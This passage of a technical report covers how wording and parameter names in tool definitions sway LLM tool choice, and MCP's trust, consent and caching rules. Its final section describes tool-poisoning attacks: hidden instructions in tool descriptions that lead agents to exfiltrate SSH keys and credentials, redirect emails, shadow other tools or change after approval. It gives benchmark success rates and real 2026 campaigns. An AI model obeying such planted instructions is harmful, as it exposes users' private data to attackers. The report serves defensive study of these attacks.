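where K is the number of services and pᵢ the share of calls that service i receives. If one of five weather services gets 60% of the calls and the others 10% each, δ is 0.4, which means that 40% of the calls would have to move to make the shares equal.

Across seven models, average bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and bias towards particular positions in the list from 0.17 to 0.50. Most of the models favoured the same services, so a supplier that one model rarely chose might not do better with another. Similarity in meaning between a tool's text and the request was the best predictor of a model's choice, though no factor fully explained the choices. Further training on text about one service also made a small Qwen model favour it, so a supplier may benefit from being widely documented online.

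### Parameter names

Parts of a definition other than the free-text description also affect which tool a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools and found that 169 tools named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. They then tested five models from 2026 on common tasks, including a weather lookup. In each comparison, the candidate tools differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter schema.

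Because models favour certain positions in a list, the researchers separated that effect from the effect of the wording. Their formula for the probability that a model picks tool i is

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ), summing over all candidates j.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the version under test and 0 if it has the alternative, β is the effect of that version, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position.

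For GPT-5.4 mini and the weather task, a description that also explained the parameters or the result had a β of 1.02. Since exp(1.02) is about 2.8, the model was 2.8 times as likely to choose that tool as one with a brief description in the same position. If one tool has the fuller description, two have the brief one, and position makes no difference, the tool with the fuller description gets 2.8 / (2.8 + 1 + 1), or 58%, of the calls instead of a third.

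Naming the parameter `location` instead of `input` had a β of 4.44. The same calculation gives 85 / (85 + 1 + 1), or 98%. For all five models, the estimates imply these shares for one favoured tool against two others:

| Model | Fuller description | `location` instead of `input` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 75% |
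| Qwen3.7-Plus | 75% | 81% |

The first column may overstate how much a fuller description helps a well-designed tool, because every candidate in those comparisons had the parameter name `input`, which is vaguer than `location` and leaves more to explain.

Some of these preferences look sensible. When the researchers renamed an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id`, the rate at which models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one fell to between 1% and 10%. With the name `receiver`, the rate was 35% to 51%. The requests contained email addresses, and the name `recipient_id` could reasonably suggest that the field required an internal number instead. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

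Other choices had little to do with the request. When candidate tools differed only in their names, models often chose the first one. In several comparisons, Qwen3.7-Plus chose by position alone.

### Flaws in published descriptions

A poor tool description can make a model fail at a task. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers for "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor design. Three small language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points, including how well it explained the tool's purpose, when to use it, its limitations and its parameters. An average score below 3 on any point counted as a smell.

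By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw. About 89% lacked adequate guidance on use, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Servers from companies such as GitHub and PayPal showed no statistically significant advantage over those from volunteers. The standard is strict, though. One of the paper's examples of a poor description is "Retrieves the content of a specific email", which most models would probably understand.

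The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the descriptions for MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance and navigation. They first ran the tools on sample tasks and recorded successes and errors, so that the model had real examples and limitations to work from. These are the results with the original and rewritten descriptions:

| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, rewritten | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
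|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Results got worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and task area.

For the first three models, the "original" figures come from the benchmark's earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of runs, such as the replacement of the web search server, may have affected the comparison. The researchers ran both the original and the rewritten descriptions only on Qwen3-Next. It solved 13 more tasks with the rewritten descriptions, a statistically significant gain, and took 26% fewer steps on average. Its rewritten descriptions were also shorter than the other models', with no examples or parameter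 explanations, because its context window was smaller. The gain in success seems real but modest, while the extra steps may depend on the length of the descriptions, the model or the use of the earlier study's figures as a baseline.

Shorter descriptions sometimes did better on the same model, too. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 40% with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrite and 67.5% with only the purpose and the guidance on use. The shorter version omitted a confusing remark that one rewritten description included under "limitations" about its own contradictions. But on navigation tasks the full rewrite did best, with 31% against 20% for the same short version. Leaving out the examples made no significant difference in any of the five combinations tested, although the samples were small. There were only 40 finance tasks, so a difference of ten percentage points is four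 tasks.

Developers can automate this kind of rewriting. Anthropic recommends using agents such as Claude Code to improve tools. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) describes training a model to write better descriptions for tools it has never seen in use. That method leaves the schemas unchanged, so it cannot fix a badly named parameter.

Optimising descriptions repeatedly may bring little extra benefit. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports on a working product in which a model had to choose between skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. The researchers showed a language model cases where the product had wrongly chosen or ignored a skill, and one rewrite of the descriptions achieved most of the available improvement.

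### JSON, Python or plain language

Format can mean the form of the definition the model reads or of the call it writes. Experiments often change both, which makes it hard to tell which one matters.

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaces ordinary function calling with plain text. The prompt describes each tool in a sentence or two, and the model writes the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A program then runs the chosen tools, and a separate step produces the reply to the user. Across ten models and 6,400 trials on customer service and mental health support, the share of trials in which the model chose exactly the right tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. GPT-5 improved from 85.9% to 92.2%, and Kimi K2 gained more than 50 percentage points.

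The tool descriptions were the same in both conditions, but their place in the prompt, the form of the call and the division of work all changed. Having to judge every tool may help a model notice a second relevant one, whatever the format. The tools also took no parameters, so a model could answer YES to a weather tool but could not specify Paris as the location.

The researchers accessed the open-weight models through one hosting company, Together. Kimi K2's large gain could therefore partly reflect a fault in Together's template or parser, which plain text avoids.

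The same experiment also tested the effect of wording. When GPT-5 nano rephrased all the prompts and tool descriptions, accuracy with ordinary function calling rose only slightly, from about 68% to 70%. With plain-text calls, it fell from 89.6% to 85.3%. Rephrasing mattered much less than the choice between function calling and plain-text calls, at least for tools with distinct purposes.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared JSON with Python on newer models. In the Python condition, each tool appeared as a function header with typed parameters, and the model wrote a script that called it. They used 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Python did at least as well as JSON for 11 of 14 models. Some of the results:

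| Model | JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about four points, so the small differences mean little. GPT-4o scored low because of the format of the call, not because of how it read the definitions. In longer scripts it wrote the characters `\n` where it needed an actual line break, and the scripts crashed.

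The researchers also tested chains of calls, in which one function's output becomes the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with Python. The functions were stand-ins that returned only their own arguments, and the model had to work out the intermediate values itself. A model can calculate the area of a square but not the temperature in Paris, so the result may not carry over to tools that fetch information.

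Neither experiment shows whether definitions work better in JSON, in Python or in OpenAI's TypeScript-like notation. The "JSON" condition doesn't guarantee that the model received JSON, because a provider may translate the definitions first. A cleaner test would vary the definition's format while keeping the call's format fixed. The fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard includes a part on format sensitivity, which EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists with web search and memory as a building block of agentic applications. The format that does best in such a test might do so only for some models, since each model is trained on particular formats.

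Developers who use a closed model through its ordinary tool interface can choose the structure of the schema but not the notation, and the evidence on structure is better. Li and colleagues offered models two versions of an issue-tracking tool, one with separate fields and one with all the parameters packed into a single object. The models chose separate fields in at least 93% of trials. The preference was weaker for a tool that takes a code repository's owner and name. When the request gave both as one path, all five models chose separate fields less often, and Qwen3.7-Plus preferred the single field.

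### Newer models and the providers' advice

None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The findings on task success probably apply least to these two models. The models in the MCP-Universe tests solved fewer than a third of the tasks, and a stronger model can infer more of what a description leaves out, or try the tool and learn from an error. It will still make mistakes when the description omits a fact that no model could guess, such as that a service returns the previous day's price.

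Preferences between equivalent tools are more likely to persist. They appeared in GPT-4.1 in 2025 and in all five models that Li and colleagues tested in August and September 2026. Greater ability doesn't automatically remove them, because a model that always picks the same one of two equally good weather tools makes no error. However, Li and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to a minimum, and a model that reasons before it chooses might give less weight to list position or unsupported praise.

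Anthropic's advice to write at least three or four sentences, and to say when to use a tool, fits most of this evidence, though there is less support for length itself. The finance results favour a clear purpose and precise guidance over a complete description, which is closer to OpenAI's suggestion to check whether an intern could use the function from the definition alone. Developers of MCP tools may also gain more from renaming a vague parameter than from adding another sentence about it.

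### Competition between suppliers

A better description can lead a model to choose one company's server over a competitor's equivalent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, took ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The new descriptions corrected errors, explained when to use the server and documented its parameters and results, without being significantly longer. A model then chose the server with the new description for 72% of 1,000 requests, and for 78% of the vaguest ones.

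The researchers compared this with 20%, the share each server would get if the model chose at random, rather than with the server's actual share before the rewrite. That share could have been higher or lower, so the true gain is uncertain. Even so, the model chose the rewritten server for at least 65% of requests in every group.

Honest suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to write descriptions that lead the model to choose their tools, especially if they charge per call. Users benefit if the supplier with the clearest description also has the best service, but these experiments give no evidence of that. A slow or expensive weather service could have a very clear description. A filter for hidden instructions would miss such a tool, as it missed the hostile tools in ToolFlood, and the instruction hierarchy would not help either.

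The application that offers the tools can reduce this bias. Shuffling the list stops one supplier from always coming first, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording. Blankenstein and colleagues propose selecting all the tools that could do the job and then picking one at random, which substantially reduced bias in their tests. But random choice sends as many calls to a bad service as to a good one, so an application would need its own records of speed, price and accuracy to do better.

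Another option is for the application, rather than the suppliers, to decide the wording. Hasan and colleagues built software that replaces descriptions on the application's side without changing the server. An application could use it to describe all competing weather tools in the same style. Parameter names are harder to standardise, because the application would have to translate each call back into the form the supplier's server accepts. The company that runs the application could also then favour a supplier through its choice of words.

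## The Model Context Protocol: definitions written by third parties

An application that gets its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) usually also uses the tool definitions their suppliers wrote. Anthropic created the protocol and, according to the MCP blog, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. When the current specification came out on July 28, 2026, the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

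### From the server to the model

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the host contains a client that exchanges messages with it. Suppose a weather company runs a server and a user connects it to a chat application. The client sends a request called `tools/list`. In the format set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the server could return this definition, with parentheses in place of the two schemas:

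```
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "title": "Current weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather in a town or city right now.",
  "inputSchema": (location and unit, defined as before),
  "outputSchema": (an object with a number called temperature),
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The host then converts the definition into the format of the model provider's `tools` parameter, and some of it gets lost on the way. When Anthropic's API fetches a server's tools itself, the list it records has only three fields per tool:

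| Field from the server | Purpose | In Anthropic's recorded list? |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifies the tool | Yes |
| `description` | Explains the tool | Yes |
| `inputSchema` | Defines the parameters | Yes |
| `title`, `icons` | Display to the user | No |
| `outputSchema` | Defines the result | No |
| `annotations` | Hints about the tool's behaviour | No |

A host that does its own conversion could copy the other fields into the description, but MCP doesn't require it to.

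The host also merges the lists from all its servers. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that hosts tell them apart, for example by prefixing each name with a server identifier. It also allows dots in names, as in `admin.tools.list`, which Anthropic's API does not accept. The host would have to rename that tool for Claude and keep the original name for calling it on the server.

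The prefix may be the only information the model gets about a definition's origin. If the host renames the weather tool `weatherco_get_current_weather`, the model can infer that it belongs with other tools that start with `weatherco`. But the model can't determine from the prefix who runs the server or whether anyone has checked it. The host also has the address it connected to. Servers report a name and version too, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nothing in the protocol verifies these, and that software should not rely on them for security decisions.

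MCP standardises the exchange between server and client, but leaves the host and the model provider to render tool descriptions for the model. The same description may therefore end up as JSON in Claude's system prompt, as a comment in the developer message of a gpt-oss model, or in a user message for Llama 3.2. The weather company can't know which form its description will take or how much authority it will have. In their August 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol (2026)), the maintainers acknowledge a similar problem with tool results, which can contain the same output in more than one form. A server developer can't know which form the model will read.

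### When the provider connects to the server

Like Anthropic's API, OpenAI's can fetch definitions directly from an MCP server. The provider then does the client's work, including carrying out the calls.

With OpenAI, the fetched list appears in the response as an item called `mcp_list_tools`. As long as the developer keeps this item in the conversation, the API doesn't fetch the list again. The developer gives each server a label and can add a description. If the developer defers loading the server's tools, the model receives only the label and description until it searches for the tools, so the developer supplies the first text it receives about the server.

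OpenAI asks for the developer's approval before it sends data to an MCP server, unless the developer turns this off. Each approval covers one call, and the developer can inspect the arguments first. But the model has already read the server's definitions by the time it proposes a call, so the approval step can stop a harmful call but does not keep a harmful description out of the context. OpenAI tells developers to use only servers they trust, because a malicious one can extract sensitive data from the model's context.

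Anthropic lets developers enable or block individual tools by name. Blocking is weaker, because a server can rename its tools. If a developer blocks a calendar server's `delete_all_events` and the server renames it `clear_calendar`, the block no longer matches, the renamed tool is on by default, and Anthropic only logs a warning on its side. A developer who disables all tools by default and enables only `search_events` would not get the renamed tool. Neither approach detects a new description under an old name, so developers worried about that have to pin the definitions.

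When Claude calls one of these tools, the response includes the name the developer gave the server in the request. The application can use this name to trace each call to its server, which is more reliable than using a name supplied by the server.

### Trust and consent in the specification

The MCP specification uses capitalised words to show how binding its rules are. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. These words have their formal meanings only in capitals, according to the opening page of a draft of the 2026 specification on the Model Context Protocol site.

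The specification requires (MUST) clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Its opening page extends this to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", but with a lower-case "should". That phrase probably covers a tool's free-text description as well, though annotations are its only example. The specification therefore has a stricter rule for annotations, which the model may never see, than for the free-text description it reads.

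The rules on consent are similar. The opening page states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", again in lower case. The formal rule, on the *Tools* page, is that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model has and, to avoid leaking data, show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. None of these rules requires a host to show the user the whole description that the model receives. The opening page also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

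The specification also doesn't define what makes a server trusted. A host has to decide which servers to trust by other means, such as a company's list of approved addresses or a reviewed directory. Anthropic's directory had more than 950 MCP servers when the company wrote *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

### Larger schemas

The new specification allows the full 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema in tool definitions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, this adds support for parameters that use choices between several schemas, conditions, and references to schemas defined elsewhere. The weather company could now define a tool that accepts either a place name or a pair of coordinates, with different rules for each.

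A host must accept such a schema, but the model may not receive all of it. For example, the early gpt-oss renderer would reduce many of these fields to `any`.

If a schema referred to a file on the weather company's website, the company could change that file after someone had reviewed the definition. Clients therefore MUST NOT fetch such files automatically, and any option to do so has to be off by default. Clients should also limit a schema's depth or the time they spend checking it, so that a malicious schema can't overload the software that validates it.

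### How long a definition stays the same

In earlier versions of MCP, a server's list of tools could change during a client's session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server with a tool called `connect_database`. Once the model called it, two more tools, `query` and `list_tables`, would appear, so someone who checked the list only at the start of the session would have missed them.

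The 2026 specification removes sessions. A server's tool list MUST NOT vary by connection or change as a side effect of another request. The database server now has to list all three tools from the start, and `query` takes a connection identifier that `connect_database` returns.

Alexander proposed the change mainly for practical reasons. Applications differed in how long they kept a session. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. Because the tool list could depend on the session, an agent with 20 subagents and five servers had to request 100 lists. It can now request five and share them among the subagents. The change should break few servers, since 90% of a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers did not use session identifiers in their own code.

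As a side effect, developers have more to explain in tool descriptions. A server that used to keep a shopping cart for each session now returns a cart identifier, which the model has to include in later calls. Alexander advises developers to state in the tool's description when the cart expires, because a rule that appears only in the server's documentation doesn't reach the model.

Servers must now also send caching information with each list. A field called `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which the client may reuse the list. If the client received the list at time t, it counts as fresh while

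now < t + `ttlMs`.

If `ttlMs` is 300,000, the client can reuse the weather tool's definition for five minutes. If the server announces a change before then, the client has to treat its copy as out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes `ttlMs` as a hint rather than a guarantee, so the server may change the tool before the five minutes are up. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit sets the value to zero by default, so every list is immediately out of date.

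A second field, `cacheScope`, determines whether different users may share a stored list. If the weather company marks its list as public, a gateway between many users and the server can keep one copy for everyone. This saves requests, but a bad definition in that copy would reach everyone until the gateway replaced it.

These are the changes that affect how far a client can rely on a definition over time:

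| Rule since July 2026 | What it rules out | What a server can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The list doesn't vary by connection | A new connection alone changing the tools | Show different tools to different accounts |
| The list doesn't change as a side effect of a request | A call making new tools appear | Change its tools at any other time |
| Every list has a `ttlMs` value | Leaving the client without any estimate | Change its tools before the time is up |
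| Tools should keep the same order if nothing has changed | Needless changes to the prompt | Depart from the recommendation |

None of these rules ties a definition to the version a user approved. The format has no field for a version number, hash or signature, so to detect a change, a client has to keep the old text and compare it with the new. The specification recommends that servers that support change notices send one when their tools change, but a malicious server can change its tools without sending one.

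The exception for accounts also makes outside checks harder, because a server may legitimately show a security researcher fewer tools than it shows a paying customer. For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 servers from two public directories in June 2025. Of the 76 that were reachable, 63 required a login before they would list their tools. An automated scan found no tool poisoning in the seven that were open, but that is too few to show how common it is. Most of the 63 were on a single hosting platform that handles logins for its customers, so login requirements may be less common elsewhere.

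### Four hints and their defaults

Annotations are the server's own statements about what a tool does. Besides a display title, MCP defines four, all optional:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | How a client could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive | True | Show a warning if true |
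| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after an error if true |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

A weather lookup with no annotations therefore counts as a tool that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. If the company sets `readOnlyHint` to true, a client that trusts the company can stop asking the user to confirm each lookup. `openWorldHint` should stay true because the forecast comes from an outside system.

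The defaults protect users only if clients apply them. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that many servers have no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. A client that treated every unannotated tool as dangerous would constantly ask for confirmation, and users might start approving calls without reading them.

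### A server vouching for itself

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the hints when they were still a proposal. He thought the information would be useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client should do with it "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. MCP's designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

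The defaults make the objection stronger because each already assumes the worst. If a client applies them strictly, a hint from an untrusted server can only repeat a default or make the client less careful. Hints can still help with a less strict client, which might show a warning for a tool marked destructive but none for a tool with no annotations.

The maintainers accept that a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files, but they still see several uses for hints. A company that runs its own servers can trust its own annotations and use them to decide which calls need confirmation. Software that enforces a company's rules can weigh a hint against other evidence. The maintainers think a title is useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a bad display name. The documentation for MCP's C# kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*,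 is closer to Hosmer's position. It warns that even the title may misdescribe the tool, and that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's annotations.

The maintainers observe that most clients treat installing a server as proof of trust and don't otherwise distinguish trusted servers from untrusted ones. OpenAI's API lets developers waive approval for every tool a server has marked read-only. This is convenient for a company's own server, but when a third party runs the server, it lets that party decide which calls need approval.

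Even accurate hints leave out some risks. A weather lookup changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint` is accurate, but its `location` field accepts any text. A model that follows a malicious instruction could put part of a private email there and so send it to the weather company. The maintainers also note that annotations don't help a model resist instructions hidden in the content it reads, and they recommend network controls or sandboxing where a firm guarantee is necessary.

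Risk also depends on which tools the user combines. The maintainers refer to Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email search tool, a web reader and a messaging tool could each have accurate annotations and still make data theft possible when used together. A client could use hints to detect this combination and require approval for sending messages after the model has read an untrusted page, but the existing hints are too coarse because `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish receiving outside content from sending data out.

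By March 2026, developers had proposed five additions, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The maintainers suggest judging each proposal partly by whether it would change what a client does and whether it would still be useful if some servers got it wrong. An interest group of server and client developers is now discussing six proposals, and its page lists open questions, such as whether tool results should also have annotations. The group can only make recommendations, and the August roadmap doesn't mention annotations among its priorities.

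### WebMCP: definitions from a web page

With MCP, someone has to connect a server before its tool definitions reach a model. WebMCP, a separate proposal by engineers at Microsoft and Google, would let a web page supply tool definitions to an AI agent in the user's browser. A weather site's JavaScript could register `get_current_weather` with a description, a parameter schema and the function that does the work. The agent could then call the function instead of looking for the right button on the page.

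The engineers published the proposal in 2025 through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose drafts are not W3C standards. Google made an early version available for testing in Chrome in February 2026.

The site's developer would normally write the definition, but websites often load scripts from advertisers and other companies. A script that runs with the page's full privileges could also register a tool, so even the site's owner may not know who wrote every definition.

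The designers want the browser to mediate between the page and the agent. They propose that the browser ask the user for permission before an agent uses a site's tools, and that a tool be able to pause for the user's confirmation, for instance before a purchase. The early drafts also restrict WebMCP to secure connections and include a read-only hint like MCP's. A secure connection lets the browser verify which site the page came from, but the site still writes the hint and the tool's description.

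## The 2025 tool-poisoning disclosure and the repairs proposed since

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, a warning that the security company Invariant Labs published on April 1, 2025, about four months after MCP's release. It demonstrates the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The attacker needed to control only the text of one tool definition.

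### Two demonstrations in Cursor

One demonstration used a tool that was supposedly for adding two numbers. Its definition had an extra text parameter, and its description contained instructions to copy two private files into that parameter without telling the user. The files were the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which often include login credentials, and an SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the tool's server.

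Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the instructions and the SSH key that was about to leave the computer.

The other demonstration used two servers, a trusted one with an email tool and a hostile one with another addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about where the email tool had to send messages. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the email to the attacker instead. The attack did not require the agent to call the addition tool.

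This works because a host normally loads a server's definitions as soon as it connects, before the user has asked for anything. Three weeks later, Trail of Bits, another security company, described the same weakness in *Jumping the line* (2025). It named the weakness "line jumping" because the hostile text reaches the model before any check on individual calls.

Invariant Labs' two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but the company gave no success rates. It also sells security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

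### Three forms of the attack

Invariant Labs described three forms, which a hostile weather company could use like this:

| Form | What the hostile text affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned definition | Calls to the same tool | The model puts private data in the weather tool's `location` field |
| Shadowing | Calls to another tool | The weather tool's description changes who receives the user's emails |
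| Change after approval ("rug pull") | Either | The description is harmless when the user approves it and hostile a week later |

Shadowing is hard to trace because a user who inspects the email tool will find nothing wrong with it, and the log will show only calls to trusted tools. Even a careful inspection at installation won't catch a change made after approval. Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem with public code libraries, where someone can publish a harmless package and add malicious code later.

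### How often it worked in 2025

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases (an earlier version had 1,312). Each case combined an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool.

The researchers put the poisoned tool's definition in the system prompt, next to the real server's definitions, and recorded which call the model made. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to do the harm. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of valid outputs. It varied with the type of attack:

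| What the poisoned description made the model do | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Misuse another tool when the user asked for the poisoned tool's function | 36.7% |
| Misuse another tool during a related task, such as creating a file | 26.7% |
| Make the call the user wanted, but with a changed argument | 46.7% |

The researchers suggest that changed arguments worked best because the call still looks like what the user asked for.

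Across 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the attack success rate averaged 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers didn't count this as a success because it is easier to notice, so the success rates understate how often the text influenced the model.

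Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions. The Qwen3 results support this for reasoning but less clearly for size:

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate by at least 22 percentage points at every size. But the 14B model resisted attacks better than the 8B model, and the 235B model resisted them better than the 32B model. Comparisons between companies don't fit the pattern well either. Attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 34.3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model. Some of the weakest models may have had low rates because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

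*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which covers 20 types of attack, also found that models that completed more tasks tended to be worse at resisting attacks. Neither benchmark shows that a capable model must be vulnerable, since companies can train models to resist these attacks.

The MCPTox rates are weak evidence about current models, because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. MCPTox also put the tool definitions directly into the system prompt, so its results may not apply when a provider renders definitions in the format its model was trained on. But it used general templates rather than tailoring the attacks to each model, so an attacker could succeed more often with automated methods such as *MCP-ITP* (2026), which generates poisoned descriptions for tools that the model never has to call.

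### What the approval screen leaves out

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, studied the gap between what a user approves and what a model receives. The study, from July 2026, used a hostile server and a client that exchanged real MCP messages. Rashidi tried eight techniques, seven of which used the tool definition and one an error message:

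| Outcome | Techniques (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| The hostile content was in the text a client would give the model | 8 |
| A simple keyword filter missed it | 4 |
| The approval screen didn't show it | 1 |
| MCP required the user to approve the tool again | 0 |

The hidden text used characters that common software doesn't display but a model's tokeniser still processes, so a reviewer would see only a short, harmless description. Other techniques needed no hidden text. One gave a hostile tool the same name as a file-reading tool that the host already trusted, and another set an unsafe default value in the parameter schema.

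Only one technique was invisible on the approval screen, but this is a best case for the user because Rashidi simulated the screen with a program that removed only invisible characters. Cursor's dialog in 2025 hid ordinary text as well. The experiment included no language model, so it shows what instructions would reach a model but not whether the model would follow them.

Rashidi got the same results with three Python libraries for building servers. One would expect this if the gap comes from MCP's rules, which don't require the approval screen to match the model's input.

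### Incidents

Attackers used poisoned definitions in at least two campaigns in 2026. In mid-February, security researchers described one called SANDWORM_MODE. According to Field Effect, it involved at least 19 malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that imitated popular developer tools. SC Media reports that the malware wrote an MCP server to a hidden folder and registered three tools whose descriptions contained instructions for AI coding assistants to steal credentials. The attackers already had code running on the victim's computer at that point, and used the descriptions to turn the victim's own agent against them. npm and GitHub have since removed the packages.

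The other campaign depended more directly on a tool definition. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported on August 12 that attackers were spreading a malicious MCP server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's code. The server offers to format and summarise text. After three tool calls, it sends new metadata with instructions to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. Since July, MCP has prohibited servers from changing their tool lists as a side effect of a call, but a hostile server can break the rule.

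These reports show that attackers distribute poisoned definitions. It is less clear how much data they have obtained this way.

Ye and colleagues describe a milder case in which nothing was stolen. It involves two real servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. In its tool's description, Exa promised the "highest quality" and strongly encouraged models to use the tool for any task involving code. In the researchers' example, this wording led a model to choose Exa's tool even though the user had asked for Context7.

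Many other MCP security problems don't involve tool definitions. Rashidi lists five published vulnerabilities and relates them to the attacks in the study, but four are flaws in client or server code. In mcp-remote, for example, a malicious server's login response could run commands on the user's computer even if the server's tool descriptions were harmless. The fifth, in a server from the software company Kong, lets instructions hidden in outside content trigger unintended requests, which is closer to an attack through tool results.

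It is hard to estimate how common tool poisoning is. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of it in 5.5%. Such signs don't prove bad intent, because honest descriptions also contain instructions to the model.

### Showing the full text

Proposed repairs can check where a definition came from, whether it has changed, or whether it is true. Showing users the full text doesn't automate any of these checks, but it gives them a chance to spot a problem.

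Invariant Labs recommended that clients show tool descriptions clearly and mark the parts that the model reads. Rashidi proposes that the approval screen match the model's input character for character, with a visible placeholder for any character it can't display. The client could instead reject definitions that contain such characters. The screen also has to show parameter descriptions and default values, since two of Rashidi's techniques used them.

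Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients, six of them with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five clients did not check tool definitions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Some showed tool descriptions on a settings page but obscured important details when the model was about to use a tool. Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline listed all of a call's arguments in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. An attacker could rely on users approving the call without scrolling to the stolen data.

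The same model gave different results in different clients. Huang and colleagues infer that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but they can't establish that from a test that uses almost only one model.

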